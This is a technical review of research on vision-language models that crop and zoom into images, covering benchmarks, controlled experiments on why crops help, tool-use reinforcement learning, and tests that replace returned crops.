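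Either way, the gain is much smaller than on Chartography and larger than Fable 5.1's on GDP.pdf. That is plausible for a figure that covers many benchmarks, because most general vision tests include plenty of questions that a model can answer from its first pass over the image, and these lower the average gain.

Google's examples involve both image inspection and calculation. In one, the model counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box on each, as in set-of-mark prompting. In another, it reads figures from a dense table and uses Python to do the arithmetic and plot the result. Using Python this way would improve a score even if the model never looked at the table again. At launch, the model zoomed in without being prompted, but users had to prompt it to rotate an image or do this kind of calculation.

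OpenAI reported that o3 scored 95.7% on V\*Bench, or about eight mistakes, which leaves later models almost no room to show an improvement. OpenAI compared o3 with its earlier models rather than with o3 answering without tools, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the tools helped. The gain over GPT-4o also reflects a year of other changes.

OpenAI also listed three limitations. Redundant tool calls made some chains of reasoning too long. The model still made basic perception mistakes, so o3 could crop the right region, misread it and give a wrong answer. It was also unreliable, because on repeated attempts at one problem it might manipulate the image in different ways, some of which led to a wrong answer. A single run can therefore misstate the effect of a tool, which is a good reason to average several runs, as Anthropic did.

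### Benchmarks that are meant to need tools

After o3 scored close to the top of V\*Bench, researchers built harder tests that require more than one well-placed crop. *InSight-o3* (2025) introduced O3-Bench, whose questions require a model to find small details in separate parts of an image, such as a map or a page of charts, and combine them in several steps. When the benchmark appeared, o3 scored 40.8%, less than half its score on V\*Bench.

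*TIR-Bench* (2025) tests image operations beyond the locating and cropping that visual search tests. Its 13 kinds of task include jigsaws, mazes and images that have to be rotated. The best of the 22 models in the original comparison answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Both results date from late 2025, and several newer generations have since replaced the models tested. The results indicate how hard the tests were then, but little about GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. A low score also doesn't establish that a test needs tools. That requires running the same model with and without them, and the answer can change with the model. For example, Fable 5.2 may directly read a chart that Fable 5.1 could read only with a container.

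## Controlled experiments on what a crop adds

Anthropic's container lets a model do many things besides cropping, but even when a plain crop helps, the reason could be the missing background, the extra tokens or the pixels recovered from the original file. Researchers have proposed four explanations of why zooming helps, and each suggests a different remedy:

1. Unused tokens. The first pass encoded the detail, but the language model made no use of it. Directing the model back to the tokens it already has would be enough.
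2. Distracting background. The rest of the picture draws the model away from the detail, so hiding it would be enough.
3. Too few tokens. The pixels arrived, but the detail fell into too few tokens to be legible. Enlarging the same pixels would be enough.
4. Missing pixels. Shrinking destroyed the detail, and only the original file can bring it back.

### Studies that support each explanation

Models struggle with small details, and cropping helps. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested this on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. When the answer covered less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5 got 39.4% right. Adding a square crop around the answer, located using human annotations, raised this to 70.0%. GPT-4o rose from 65.8% to 75.6% on the same questions, but only from 69.2% to 71.7% when the answer covered 5% of the image or more.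 LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 × 336 pixels, so its crop supplied new pixels, more tokens and less background all at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, had earlier found that small size and poor image quality independently lower accuracy, and that the object's position and nearby distractors also matter.

The TextVQA experiments also showed that models attend to the correct region even when they answer wrongly. Zhang and colleagues used this to build ViCrop, which chooses where to crop without any training. One version measures how strongly the first token of the answer attends to each part of the image, then divides by the same measurement for a generic request to describe the image. This cancels out areas that attract attention whatever the question. ViCrop then slides windows of several sizes over the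 resulting map, chooses one that stands out from its surroundings, and gives the model the enlarged crop along with the full image. On V\*Bench, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3% and InstructBLIP's from 35.6%, about the level of guessing, to 42.4%. ViCrop helps less with counting and with relations between objects because it selects only one region.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *HiDe* that background distracts models. When they enlarged whole V\*Bench images without cropping them, they found no stable gain for Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3, and accuracy sometimes fell on questions about two objects. When they kept the size fixed and gradually masked everything outside the target, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. Trimming away the blank areas raised it further, while adding more blank space lowered it. Similarly, when Schild and de Melo replaced the irrelevant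 parts of high-resolution photographs with white, all the models they tested improved.

HiDe, the method that Liu and colleagues built on these findings, uses the attention of each meaningful word in the question instead of the first token of the answer. It can therefore find several objects, which it cuts out and packs into a compact image that keeps their relative positions. Adding this image raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V\*Bench from 79.1% to 92.1%, though the higher figure is somewhat inflated because the team chose the method's settings on V\*Bench itself. With the same settings, the model's score on HR-Bench 8K rose from 67.9% to 75.4%.

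Two other teams argue that the first encoding of the image often already contains the answer. In *Thinking Once Is Enough*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen-style models up to a chosen layer and then deleted visual tokens. Keeping only the tokens inside the target's box worked better than keeping the same number of random tokens, and at some layers better than keeping everything. Deleting the target's tokens lowered accuracy, even though far more tokens remained. Their method, Thinking-Once, keeps the tokens that the question's words attend to, plus a coarse summary of the background, and never encodes the image again. It added 9.9 points on V\*Bench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 3.1 on average across five models. In *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement*, Shi, Mei and colleagues (2026) located the relevant regions by hand and inserted those regions' existing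 tokens a second time. This improved V\*Bench accuracy by 3% without any training.

Enlarging an image by interpolation tests the third explanation, because it adds tokens but no detail. Schild and de Melo enlarged whole images by a factor of 1.5 to 6 for ten models on 1,000 questions from five general benchmarks. The models corrected 30 to 48% of the answers they had first got wrong, but kept only 68 to 89% of those they had first got right. A model that guesses again on a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right option, so some of these changes are probably luck, and separating luck from a real effect requires a control.

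### Eight second looks at the same region

Ge and colleagues tested all four explanations on the same wrong answers. They ran three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, on V\*Bench and ZoomBench, and also ran the two Qwen models on 1,000 TextVQA questions. They varied the first-pass budget. On V\*Bench and ZoomBench, the tightest budget reduced the image to one seventeenth of its original pixels, or about a quarter of its original length on each side. Looser budgets shrank the image 4-fold or hardly at all.

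For each wrong answer, they cropped the original file at the target's annotated position and added the crop to the first-pass image. They kept the case only if the model then answered correctly, with more probability on the right answer than on all the others combined, and if a sham crop of the same size from a random place failed. This left 2,753 failures that a perfectly placed crop fixes.

The team then gave the model eight different second looks at the region in each failure. They used the model's own software to reconstruct the exact shrunken image the encoder had received, so they could enlarge those same pixels. The table shows the share of failures each look fixed on V\*Bench and ZoomBench when the first pass had shrunk the image at least 2-fold. The ranges cover the three models, and the sham column gives the result of the same operation on a random region.

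| Second look | What the model receives | Fixed | Fixed by sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | First-pass image, then the region's existing tokens again | 4–9% | 1–4% |
| Region's tokens alone | Only those tokens, positioned as a new image | 13–25% | 7–14% |
| Region's tokens in place | Only those tokens, at their original positions | 14–27% | 6–16% |
| Masked background | Shrunken image with one colour outside the region, encoded again | 23–38% | 9–15% |
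| Small crop | Shrunken image, plus a crop of it at the same size | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Small crop of the original | The same, but cut from the original file and shrunk to match | 20–27% | 1–4% |
| Enlarged crop | Shrunken image, plus an enlarged crop of it | 65–74% | 1–2% |
| Enlarged crop of the original | The same size and number of tokens, but cut from the original file | 100% by definition | 0% by definition |

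The two small crops are nearly identical, and they fixed nearly the same failures. Enlarging the crop so that it took up more tokens roughly tripled the number of fixes, although it added no detail. At 17-fold shrinking, the enlarged crop fixed 47 to 73% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, while its sham fixed 1 to 3%. So in many of these cases the information had reached the model but was too small for it to use.

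### How often new pixels were necessary

Several second looks can fix the same failure, so the percentages in the table overlap. Ge and colleagues therefore assigned each failure to the least demanding remedy that worked while its sham did not. Reusing tokens is the least demanding because it needs no new encoding, followed by isolating the region, enlarging the pixels already received, and going back to the original image. This rule favours the less demanding explanations when more than one would work. The table gives the average over the models, in percent.

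| Test and shrinking | Unused tokens | Distracting background | Too few tokens | Missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, 17-fold | 13 | 22 | 42 | 23 |
| V\*Bench, 4-fold | 24 | 29 | 35 | 12 |
| ZoomBench, 17-fold | 12 | 15 | 32 | 41 |
| ZoomBench, 4-fold | 23 | 25 | 29 | 23 |
| TextVQA, 17-fold | 5 | 10 | 36 | 50 |
| TextVQA, 4-fold | 17 | 20 | 41 | 23 |

New pixels were necessary to correct 23 to 50% of the failures at 17-fold shrinking and 12 to 23% at 4-fold. In one of these failures, Qwen2.5-VL identified a spider on a sail in a photograph as a bird after every look that used only the shrunken image, and answered correctly when it received the original pixels.

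The two budget conditions do not cover exactly the same questions, because a model with a finer first pass makes fewer mistakes. But in 304 cases the same model failed the same question at both budgets and the crop fixed it both times. Among these, the share that needed new pixels fell from 45% at the smaller budget to 16% at the larger one. A regression on all the failures gave a similar result. Each doubling of the factor by which the image was shrunk multiplied the odds of needing new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. Target size had no effect on those odds on V\*Bench and ZoomBench, though enlargement was more likely to be the remedy when the target was smaller.

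A crop can help even when the original image has not been shrunk. At the largest budget, the two Qwen models received the V\*Bench photographs at their original size, and the crop still added 11 to 15 points.

From these results the team derived a rule for zooming: enlarge the pixels already at hand, and fetch the original only if the model gives its answer less than 90% probability. On the V\*Bench and ZoomBench failures at 17-fold shrinking, the rule fetched the originals for 36 to 68% of cases and kept 81 to 98% of the fixes. Because each fetch requires a second encoding, the rule takes 1.36 to 1.68 encodings per case, while cropping the original straight away takes one and keeps every fix. An ordinary crop tool already has the original file, so the rule makes sense only where fetching the original takes substantial resources.

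### How far to enlarge

To find the best enlargement, Ge and colleagues took the failures from the tightest budget and showed the region at 1 to 32 times its first-pass width and height. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent of failures fixed:

| Enlargement per side | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, shrunken image | 13 | 54 | 62 | 72 | 69 |
| V\*Bench, original file | 13 | 51 | 90 | 100 | 97 |
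| TextVQA, shrunken image | 5 | 36 | 49 | 47 | 38 |
| TextVQA, original file | 6 | 71 | 97 | 95 | 94 |

For objects, crops of the shrunken image came close to their best result across the three models at 6 to 12 times the first-pass size per side, which means 36 to 144 times as many tokens. At this budget the original file holds about four times as much detail per side as the shrunken image, so enlarging a crop of the original beyond 4× adds no detail. Yet enlarging such crops from 4× to 8× fixed another 8 to 27% of the object failures, so the models evidently benefit from size as well as detail.

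On text, performance with crops of the shrunken image roughly peaked at 4× magnification, and the Qwen models lost 16 to 18 points between 8× and 32×. Interpolation can't restore the strokes of a letter once shrinking has merged them, but a bag's colour is still visible in a blurred image. Crops from the original file fixed about nine in ten text failures at 3× and stayed at that level at higher magnifications.

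These tests also lower the estimate of how often new pixels are necessary. In the first experiment, the tightest budget limited text crops to 64 tokens, too few to enlarge most of them by even 4×. A failure can be counted as fixable without new pixels if a look that uses fewer tokens fixes it, or if some enlargement of the shrunken image fixes it and the sham does not. By that count, 68 to 94% of the failures at the tightest budget needed no new pixels. New pixels were still needed for 27 to 35% of the text failures, compared with 6 to 17% on V\*Bench.

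### How the first-pass budget explains earlier disagreements

The pixel budget differed greatly between the earlier studies. An average V\*Bench photograph has about 3.6 million pixels, so LLaVA-1.5 received about one pixel in 31, a smaller share than in any of Ge and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues, who argued that background was the explanation, allowed 16,384 tokens per image. For Qwen2.5-VL that is 12.8 million pixels, so the model received the photographs at full resolution. In Ge and colleagues' results, reusing tokens and isolating the region also fix most of the failures near the original size.

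Liu and colleagues also reran ViCrop on newer models, and once with Qwen2.5-VL limited to 512 tokens. Combined with the original LLaVA-1.5 result, these runs show how the same method fared at different levels of shrinking (V\*Bench, percent correct):

| Model | Shrinking of an average photograph | Without ViCrop | With ViCrop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | about 31-fold | 42.4 | 62.3 | 19.9 |
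| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 512 tokens | about 9-fold | 59.7 | 68.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 79.1 | 82.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 83.8 | 83.8 | 0.0 |

The models also differ in other ways, but the two middle rows use the same model. HiDe's score also depends on the token budget. With 512 tokens, HiDe raised Qwen2.5-VL by 13.6 points to 73.3%, which is 19 points below HiDe's score with the full budget.

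Enlarging the whole image fails for a different reason. Doubling each side of an average V\*Bench photograph raises its token count in Qwen2.5-VL from about 4,500 to 18,000, and nearly all of the new tokens show background. An enlarged crop adds a few hundred tokens, nearly all on or around the target. Enlarging a region can therefore help even when enlarging the whole picture doesn't, so Liu and colleagues' negative result doesn't rule out the third explanation.

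Liu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising until they had masked the whole background, but Mao and colleagues found that moderate masking helped and heavy masking hurt. Mao and colleagues attribute the harm to the many questions about relations or comparisons that depend on the surroundings. HiDe's own results give this explanation some support, since it scored 92.1% when the model also received the original image and 90.1% without it.

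The share of failures due to unused tokens is also uncertain. Ge and colleagues tested only the simplest kind of reuse, putting existing tokens back in at the start. Thinking-Once intervenes in the middle of the network and may recover failures that Ge and colleagues attributed to another cause.

### When a well-placed crop does harm

Adding the perfectly placed crop also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Ge and colleagues counted 3 to 53 such questions for each combination of model, benchmark and budget, or 2 to 4% of the questions on V\*Bench and TextVQA and 3 to 6% on ZoomBench. The highest count was for Qwen3-VL on ZoomBench at the tightest budget, where the crop corrected 135 wrong answers and made 53 right answers wrong.

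As the resolution of the first pass increases, cropping fixes fewer answers but spoils about as many. On TextVQA at the original resolution, cropping fixed 19 of Qwen3-VL's answers and spoiled 39, though the count of fixes is stricter because it excludes any that a sham crop also achieved. The model's accuracy stayed at 75%, so even perfect cropping did not improve it here.

Ge and colleagues did not investigate the spoiled answers, but one likely cause is the loss of layout. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the regions HiDe had found, placed one after another, along with the original image. On V\*Bench questions about the relative position of two objects, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.7%. When they arranged the same regions in their original layout, accuracy rose to 88.2%. ViCrop, which shows one region, lowered accuracy on these questions by 3.9 to 5.2 points for all three of the newer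 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they tested. Its box often left out much of the second object.

### Given regions, small models

The experiments by Ge and colleagues show what a model needs once it is told where to look. Normally the model has to find the region itself, and at the tightest budget the models' own boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19 to 62% of questions. With those boxes, 33 to 78% of the failures were not fixed by any second look, so at coarse budgets finding the region was the larger obstacle. The experiments also leave out every mistake that a perfect crop cannot fix. On ZoomBench, such mistakes are the majority at most budgets, and accuracy with the crop never exceeded 56%.

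The choice of random regions hardly affects the results. When the team drew a second set of random regions, 95% of the failures on V\*Bench and ZoomBench and 99% of those on TextVQA kept the same explanation. But all three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the benchmarks are weighted towards small objects that are easy to name.

Larger models have similar problems, though less often. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, asking them to find every copy of a symbol or object in an image. The object's width in tokens and the amount one request had to search and report predicted the misses. Packing eight pieces of an architectural drawing into one request to GPT-5.6, with no change in the tokens per symbol, lowered the share of symbols it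 found from 77% to 47%. This drop is consistent with the distracting-background explanation, although the model also had more to report.

Crops in that study helped only if they did not shrink the object. When objects were less than 1.5 tokens wide in the whole image, splitting the image without shrinking any part of it raised the share of such objects found by 10 to 46 percentage points on average. One common method resizes a drawing so that every symbol is 44 pixels wide, then cuts the drawing up. On a small drawing, this shrank the symbols from 2.9 tokens wide to 1.4, and GPT-5.4 found three quarters of them instead of all.

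Newer models can read smaller objects. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 receive the same number of tokens per image, but Gemini 3.8 needed objects 0.76 tokens wide to reach 90% recall and precision, while Gemini 4 needed only 0.29. On a set of 34 architectural drawings, splitting the image raised the share of symbols found from 62% to 90% for Gemini 3.8, from 85% to 98% for Gemini 4, and from 97% to 100% for GPT-6.1. The third explanation therefore applies to fewer images with each generation, but very large images remain a problem. Shi and colleagues describe a drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels that has to fit into 2,500 tokens, which leaves its symbols 0.4 tokens wide. Making them 1.5 tokens wide everywhere takes at least 37,000 tokens, however a model or program divides the drawing.

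## Tracking accuracy with and without the tool during training

Reported gains in models trained to crop can come from better cropping, better answers on the first pass, or the mere presence of a tool no longer disrupting the model. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* by testing models with and without the tool throughout training.

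Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been specifically trained to crop, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to crop. The training set had about 15,000 questions, four fifths of them from the Thyme and Mini-o3 training data. They used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no bonus for tool calls. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 80 updates until update 1,600, for a total of 21 including the starting model. They tested each checkpoint on V\*Bench, HR-Bench at 4K and 8K, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe, once answering directly and once with a crop tool that the model could use or ignore.

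### Failures fixed and successes lost

Call a question a failure if the model gets it wrong under direct answering, and a success if it gets it right. Giving the model a tool can then change the score in four ways:

| | The model calls the tool | The model doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure becomes correct | gain | gain |
| Success becomes wrong | loss | loss |

The right-hand column is needed because the prompt has to describe the tool, and a changed prompt can change an answer even if the model never makes a call. All other questions keep their result, so the following is always true:

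tool gap = failures fixed after a call + failures fixed without a call − successes lost after a call − successes lost without a call

Each quantity is a share of all questions. In symbols:

G = F·c·f + F·(1 − c)·f′ − S·k·b − S·(1 − k)·b′

Here F is the share of failures and S = 1 − F is the share of successes. The model calls the tool on a fraction c of the failures and a fraction k of the successes. Among questions with a call, a fraction f of the failures becomes correct and a fraction b of the successes becomes wrong. Among questions without a call, these fractions are f′ and b′.

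The same tool can help one model and hurt another, depending on how often each fails without it. Suppose a model calls its tool on every question, and this fixes 30% of its failures and breaks 5% of its successes. The two terms for questions without a call are then zero, and the gap is 0.30·F − 0.05·S, where F and S are the shares of questions the model gets wrong and right without the tool. The tool helps if S is less than six times F and hurts if it is more.

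| Accuracy under direct answering | Failures fixed | Successes lost | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 points | 4.0 points | +2.0 |
| 85.7% | 4.3 points | 4.3 points | 0 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 4.5 points | −1.5 |

If the tool fixes a fraction f of the model's failures and spoils a fraction b of its successes, it breaks even when accuracy without the tool is f / (f + b). With f = 0.30 and b = 0.05, that is about 86%. Above that level, the tool spoils more answers than it fixes. The gap between accuracy with and without the tool can therefore shrink, or turn negative, just because the model has become better at answering directly.

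The example also shows that a strong model benefits a lot from avoiding losses. At 90% accuracy, raising the fix rate by half, to 45%, would only bring the gap up to zero, while cutting breakage from 5% to 2% would bring it to +1.2 points.

### Fewer losses, but hardly more fixes

The next table gives Ma and colleagues' averages over the six tests, in percent, with gaps calculated from the unrounded scores.

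| | Qwen2.5-VL, start | Qwen2.5-VL, end | Qwen3-VL, start | Qwen3-VL, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Tool available | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Tool gap | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.2 | +4.9 |
| Failures fixed, when the model calls | 9.7 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 |
| Successes lost, when the model calls | 39.8 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |

Direct answering improved by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 16 for Qwen3-VL. The vision encoder stayed frozen during training, so the gain came from the language model making better use of the tokens it already received.

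For both models, the fall in breakage is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, but the change in the fix rate is not, since its 95% confidence intervals at the start and end of training overlap. Early in training, Qwen2.5-VL also lost many successes without calling the tool, and the decline in these losses accounted for most of its reduction in harm. For Qwen3-VL, most of the reduction came from fewer losses after a tool call.

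Ma and colleagues summarized the tool's contribution as one number. At every checkpoint, they measured how much direct accuracy and the tool gap had each changed since the start of training. They scaled the six tests to the same range, then added up the sizes of each change over all of training. The tool gap accounted for 30% of the combined total in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL.

These shares are easy to misread because they ignore the direction of the change. Qwen3-VL's tool gap shrank by 3.3 points because direct answering improved more than the score with the tool, so its share of 0.22 doesn't mean that 22% of its improvement came from the tool. Qwen2.5-VL's gap rose by 8.4 points, but 6.4 of those only removed the disadvantage it started with.

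The share of the improvement that counts as tool-related also depends on how poorly the untrained model does with the tool. With the tool available, untrained Qwen2.5-VL scored 74.9% on V\*Bench in Ma and colleagues' tests but 15.7% in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (Helm and Gurevych, 2026), presumably because the prompt or call format differed. If training started from 15.7%, most of the improvement with the tool would count as tool-related, although the finished model might be no better at cropping.

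The fix rate could stay flat even if a model gets better at cropping, because the remaining failures get harder as the model learns to answer the easier ones directly. To check for this, Ma and colleagues also tracked the questions that the starting model had failed. Calls fixed a growing share of these, but by then the model could answer many of the fixed questions without a call. On the questions that it still failed when answering directly, the fix rate barely moved.

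### The cost of describing a tool

A short description of the crop tool precedes the question. It gives the tool's name, what it does, and what a call must contain (the corners of the box, a label for the object and the number of the image). Ma and colleagues tested the two starting models with this description in the prompt but with the tool blocked. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

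| | No tool mentioned | Tool described but forbidden | Tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

The description with a blocked tool cost Qwen2.5-VL 5.8 points and Qwen3-VL 13.0. On V\*Bench alone, Qwen3-VL fell from 82.7% to 57.1%.

The 13-point loss probably overstates the harm from the text itself. When Qwen3-VL was free to crop, the questions on which it made no call moved its score by only about one point in each direction. It most likely loses more when cropping is blocked because Alibaba trained it to crop when its prompt includes such a description. Qwen2.5-VL scored almost the same whether the tool was blocked or available, which suggests that the changed prompt caused much of the loss.

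If researchers block the tool but leave its description in the prompt, Qwen3-VL's measured tool gap is 21.2 points instead of 8.2. Ma and colleagues therefore removed the description for direct answering.

Text-only models show similar losses. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school maths problems with distracting sentences added. Moving from ordinary written reasoning to a tool-style prompt, with no tool to call, lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B, 4.0 for GPT-4.1-mini and 12.8 for Qwen3-32B. Letting the models call a dummy calculator that returned useless output lowered accuracy by another 28 to 54 points, and replacing it with a working calculator recovered only 21 to 28. All three models were most accurate with ordinary written reasoning. The dummy calculator is an artificial handicap, like the blocked crop tool, so the losses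 from the prompt format are the fairer comparison.

### What the remaining failures look like

Ma and colleagues examined the questions from V\*Bench, HR-Bench 4K and the hard part of VisualProbe that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong under direct answering both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still failed 370 of these, 271 without calling the tool and 99 with at least one call. Two of the researchers labelled all 99 failures with a call and a random 100 of the 271 without one. The last column scales their labels up to all 370.

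| What went wrong | Labelled cases | Estimated share of the 370 |
|---|---|---|
| No call, although the model should have made one | 82 of 100 | 60% |
| No call, and not clearly a missed opportunity | 18 of 100 | 13% |
| Call, but the crop was of the wrong region | 52 of 99 | 14% |
| Call with the right crop, but a wrong answer | 37 of 99 | 10% |
| Call with the right crop, but the detail was still too small or unclear | 10 of 99 | 3% |

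Missed calls are the largest group by far, but calling the tool more often would probably help little. When this model did call the tool on a failure, it fixed the answer only 13% of the time across the six tests. At that rate, cropping on all of the roughly 220 missed opportunities would correct about 30 answers, and each extra call on a success could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

In a variant of the training, Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that included a tool call. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, both on questions it got wrong without the tool and on those it got right. It therefore corrected more wrong answers but also turned more right answers wrong. Qwen3-VL, which already tended to crop, hardly changed.

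When a tool call did fix a failure, the crop had usually helped. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the 269 failures that calls fixed at the end of training. All three agreed that the crop had helped in 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's cases, but in only 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's. In the rest, the model may have reached the right answer for another reason.

### Does practice with a tool improve direct answering?

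Ma and colleagues use direct accuracy to measure what the model can do without the tool. But if practice with crops also teaches the model to read the whole image better, part of the improvement in direct answering is due to the tool.

They tested this by repeating the training without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then reached 64.4% when answering directly, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL reached 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. Across the 21 checkpoints, the two versions differed by less than two points on average. In this setting, training with the tool made almost no difference to direct answering.

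Helm and Gurevych ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-VL. They trained one version without tools and three with a crop tool, each with a different extra reward. Two of the rewards are the bonuses from Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes. The third, their own, is higher if the text the model writes after a crop fits that crop better than it fits a wrong crop nearby. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over V\*Bench, the two HR-Bench sets and MME-RealWorld, another test with large images.

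| Training | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 13.2 |
| No tool | 72.6 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner's reward | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| DeepEyes's reward | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Helm and Gurevych's reward | 73.7 | 75.4 |

Training without a tool added 15 points. Mini-o3, the best earlier system in the comparison, scored 76.1%, 18.6 points above the untrained model, so training without a tool achieved about 80% of that gain. This agrees well with Ma and colleagues' result.

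All three versions trained with a tool also did slightly better without the tool than the version that never had one. Helm and Gurevych suspected that the model had learned something lasting from writing out the positions of objects. But when they repeated the experiment with InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, every version trained with a tool did worse without the tool than the version that never had one. They concluded that the small benefit was specific to Qwen2.5-VL.

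The best evidence for a lasting benefit comes from *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026), which continued training Mini-o3 on 1,200 questions about the 3D positions and orientations of objects. Small details matter less for these questions than in visual search. One of the rewards keeps the model's attempts varied by favoring higher entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its choice of the next token. The study tested the model on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 such questions.

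| Training | Attempts with a crop, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| The same, tool banned | none | 58.1% |
| Added bonus for using the tool | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Added reward for variety | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Added reward for variety, tool banned | none | 57.8% |

Under the ordinary reward, banning the tool lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance and is in line with the small differences Ma and colleagues found. With the reward for variety, banning the tool lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, even though the version that had the tool almost never used it by the end. Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, useful during training but not needed afterwards. They found that the reward for variety led the model to crop more widely spread regions early in training, which may have taught it which parts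 of a scene matter. They reported the best accuracy this version reached during training, which slightly overstates its performance, but they did the same for the version with the tool banned.

Crops can also improve direct answering when they are used to make training data. Wei and colleagues had strong models write questions and answers about crops that covered less than a tenth of an image. They then trained smaller models to answer the same questions from the full image, with a box drawn around the region during training but not at test time. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version scored 88.0% on V\*Bench with no tool, against 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 88.2% for Mini-o3 with its tool. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) argues that ordinary training with tools passes the tool's abilities on to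 the model only incidentally and unreliably, so it trains the model directly to predict what the tool would return.

### One tool and two models

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to cropping, and both of their models are small. Their result doesn't rule out that even small models can learn to use a crop tool well. Before this training began, the tool already raised Qwen3-VL from 53.0% to 61.2%. The gain was 7.4 points on V\*Bench and 14.9 on the easy part of VisualProbe, but only 1.4 on HR-Bench 8K. Tool calls also fixed four times as large a share of Qwen3-VL's failures as of Qwen2.5-VL's. The two models differ in other ways, but Alibaba's earlier training with tools is a likely cause of this difference. According to Helm and Gurevych, Alibaba rewarded Qwen3-VL for making about as many tool calls as a larger model judged suitable for the question.

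The choice of test also matters. Helm and Gurevych built one in which each image is a grid of photographs of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. The model has to say whether a numbered cell shows a muffin or a chihuahua. The figures below are percentages for Qwen2.5-VL trained with DeepEyes's reward, with 400 questions for each grid.

| Grid | Without the tool | With the tool | Tool gap |
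|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 85.5 | 79.0 | −6.5 |
| 4 × 4 | 86.3 | 95.3 | +9.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 67.3 | 88.5 | +21.3 |
| 16 × 16 | 56.3 | 75.3 | +19.0 |

On the largest grid, the model without the tool does little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and one well-placed crop fixes many of its failures. When a single photograph fills the whole image, there is nothing to search for, and the tool mostly turns right answers into wrong ones. The version trained without any tool scored 58.5% on the largest grid, so training the model to answer directly could not replace cropping here.

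Cui and colleagues extended the analysis of gains and losses to other tools. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a text reader, a chart reader and an object detector that crops what it finds. Like Ma and colleagues, they rewarded only correct answers, but they chose the training questions differently. For each question, they continued the model's own reasoning four times with the tool's result and four times without it, to see whether the result changed the outcome. In half of the questions in the reinforcement learning set, a tool could fix the model's failure, and in a quarter, the tool did harm.

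They report consistently positive net gains from the tools. Their method scored 84.3% on V\*Bench and 88.3% on the text-reading test OCRBench, compared with 81.5% and 81.4% for ordinary GRPO on the same data. Fixes may therefore have stagnated in Ma and colleagues' training partly because a crop could fix the model's answer on few of the practice questions. But a text reader or a chart reader is a separate trained model that can supply information the main model could not extract itself, so gains with these tools do not show that a model has become better at cropping.

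## Experiments that replace or remove the returned image

A model can crop an image and then give the answer it would have given anyway. The tool gap doesn't show this, because it is based only on whether answers were right. To find out whether models use the returned image, several teams have let them call the tool as usual and then sent back the wrong image or none.

### Wrong crops and wrong words

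Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, two models trained to crop. They took finished attempts in which the model had cropped, kept the written reasoning, and replaced each crop with either random noise or a part of the image that hardly overlapped with it. The model then answered again. For comparison, they left the crops alone and had GPT-4o insert one mistake in the reasoning, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

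| Model | Test | Wrong crop | Noise | Mistake in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\*Bench | −1.05 | −0.52 | −13.09 |
| | HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −0.63 | −13.25 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | +0.50 | −9.00 |
| Pixel Reasoner | V\*Bench | −1.64 | +0.55 | −8.20 |
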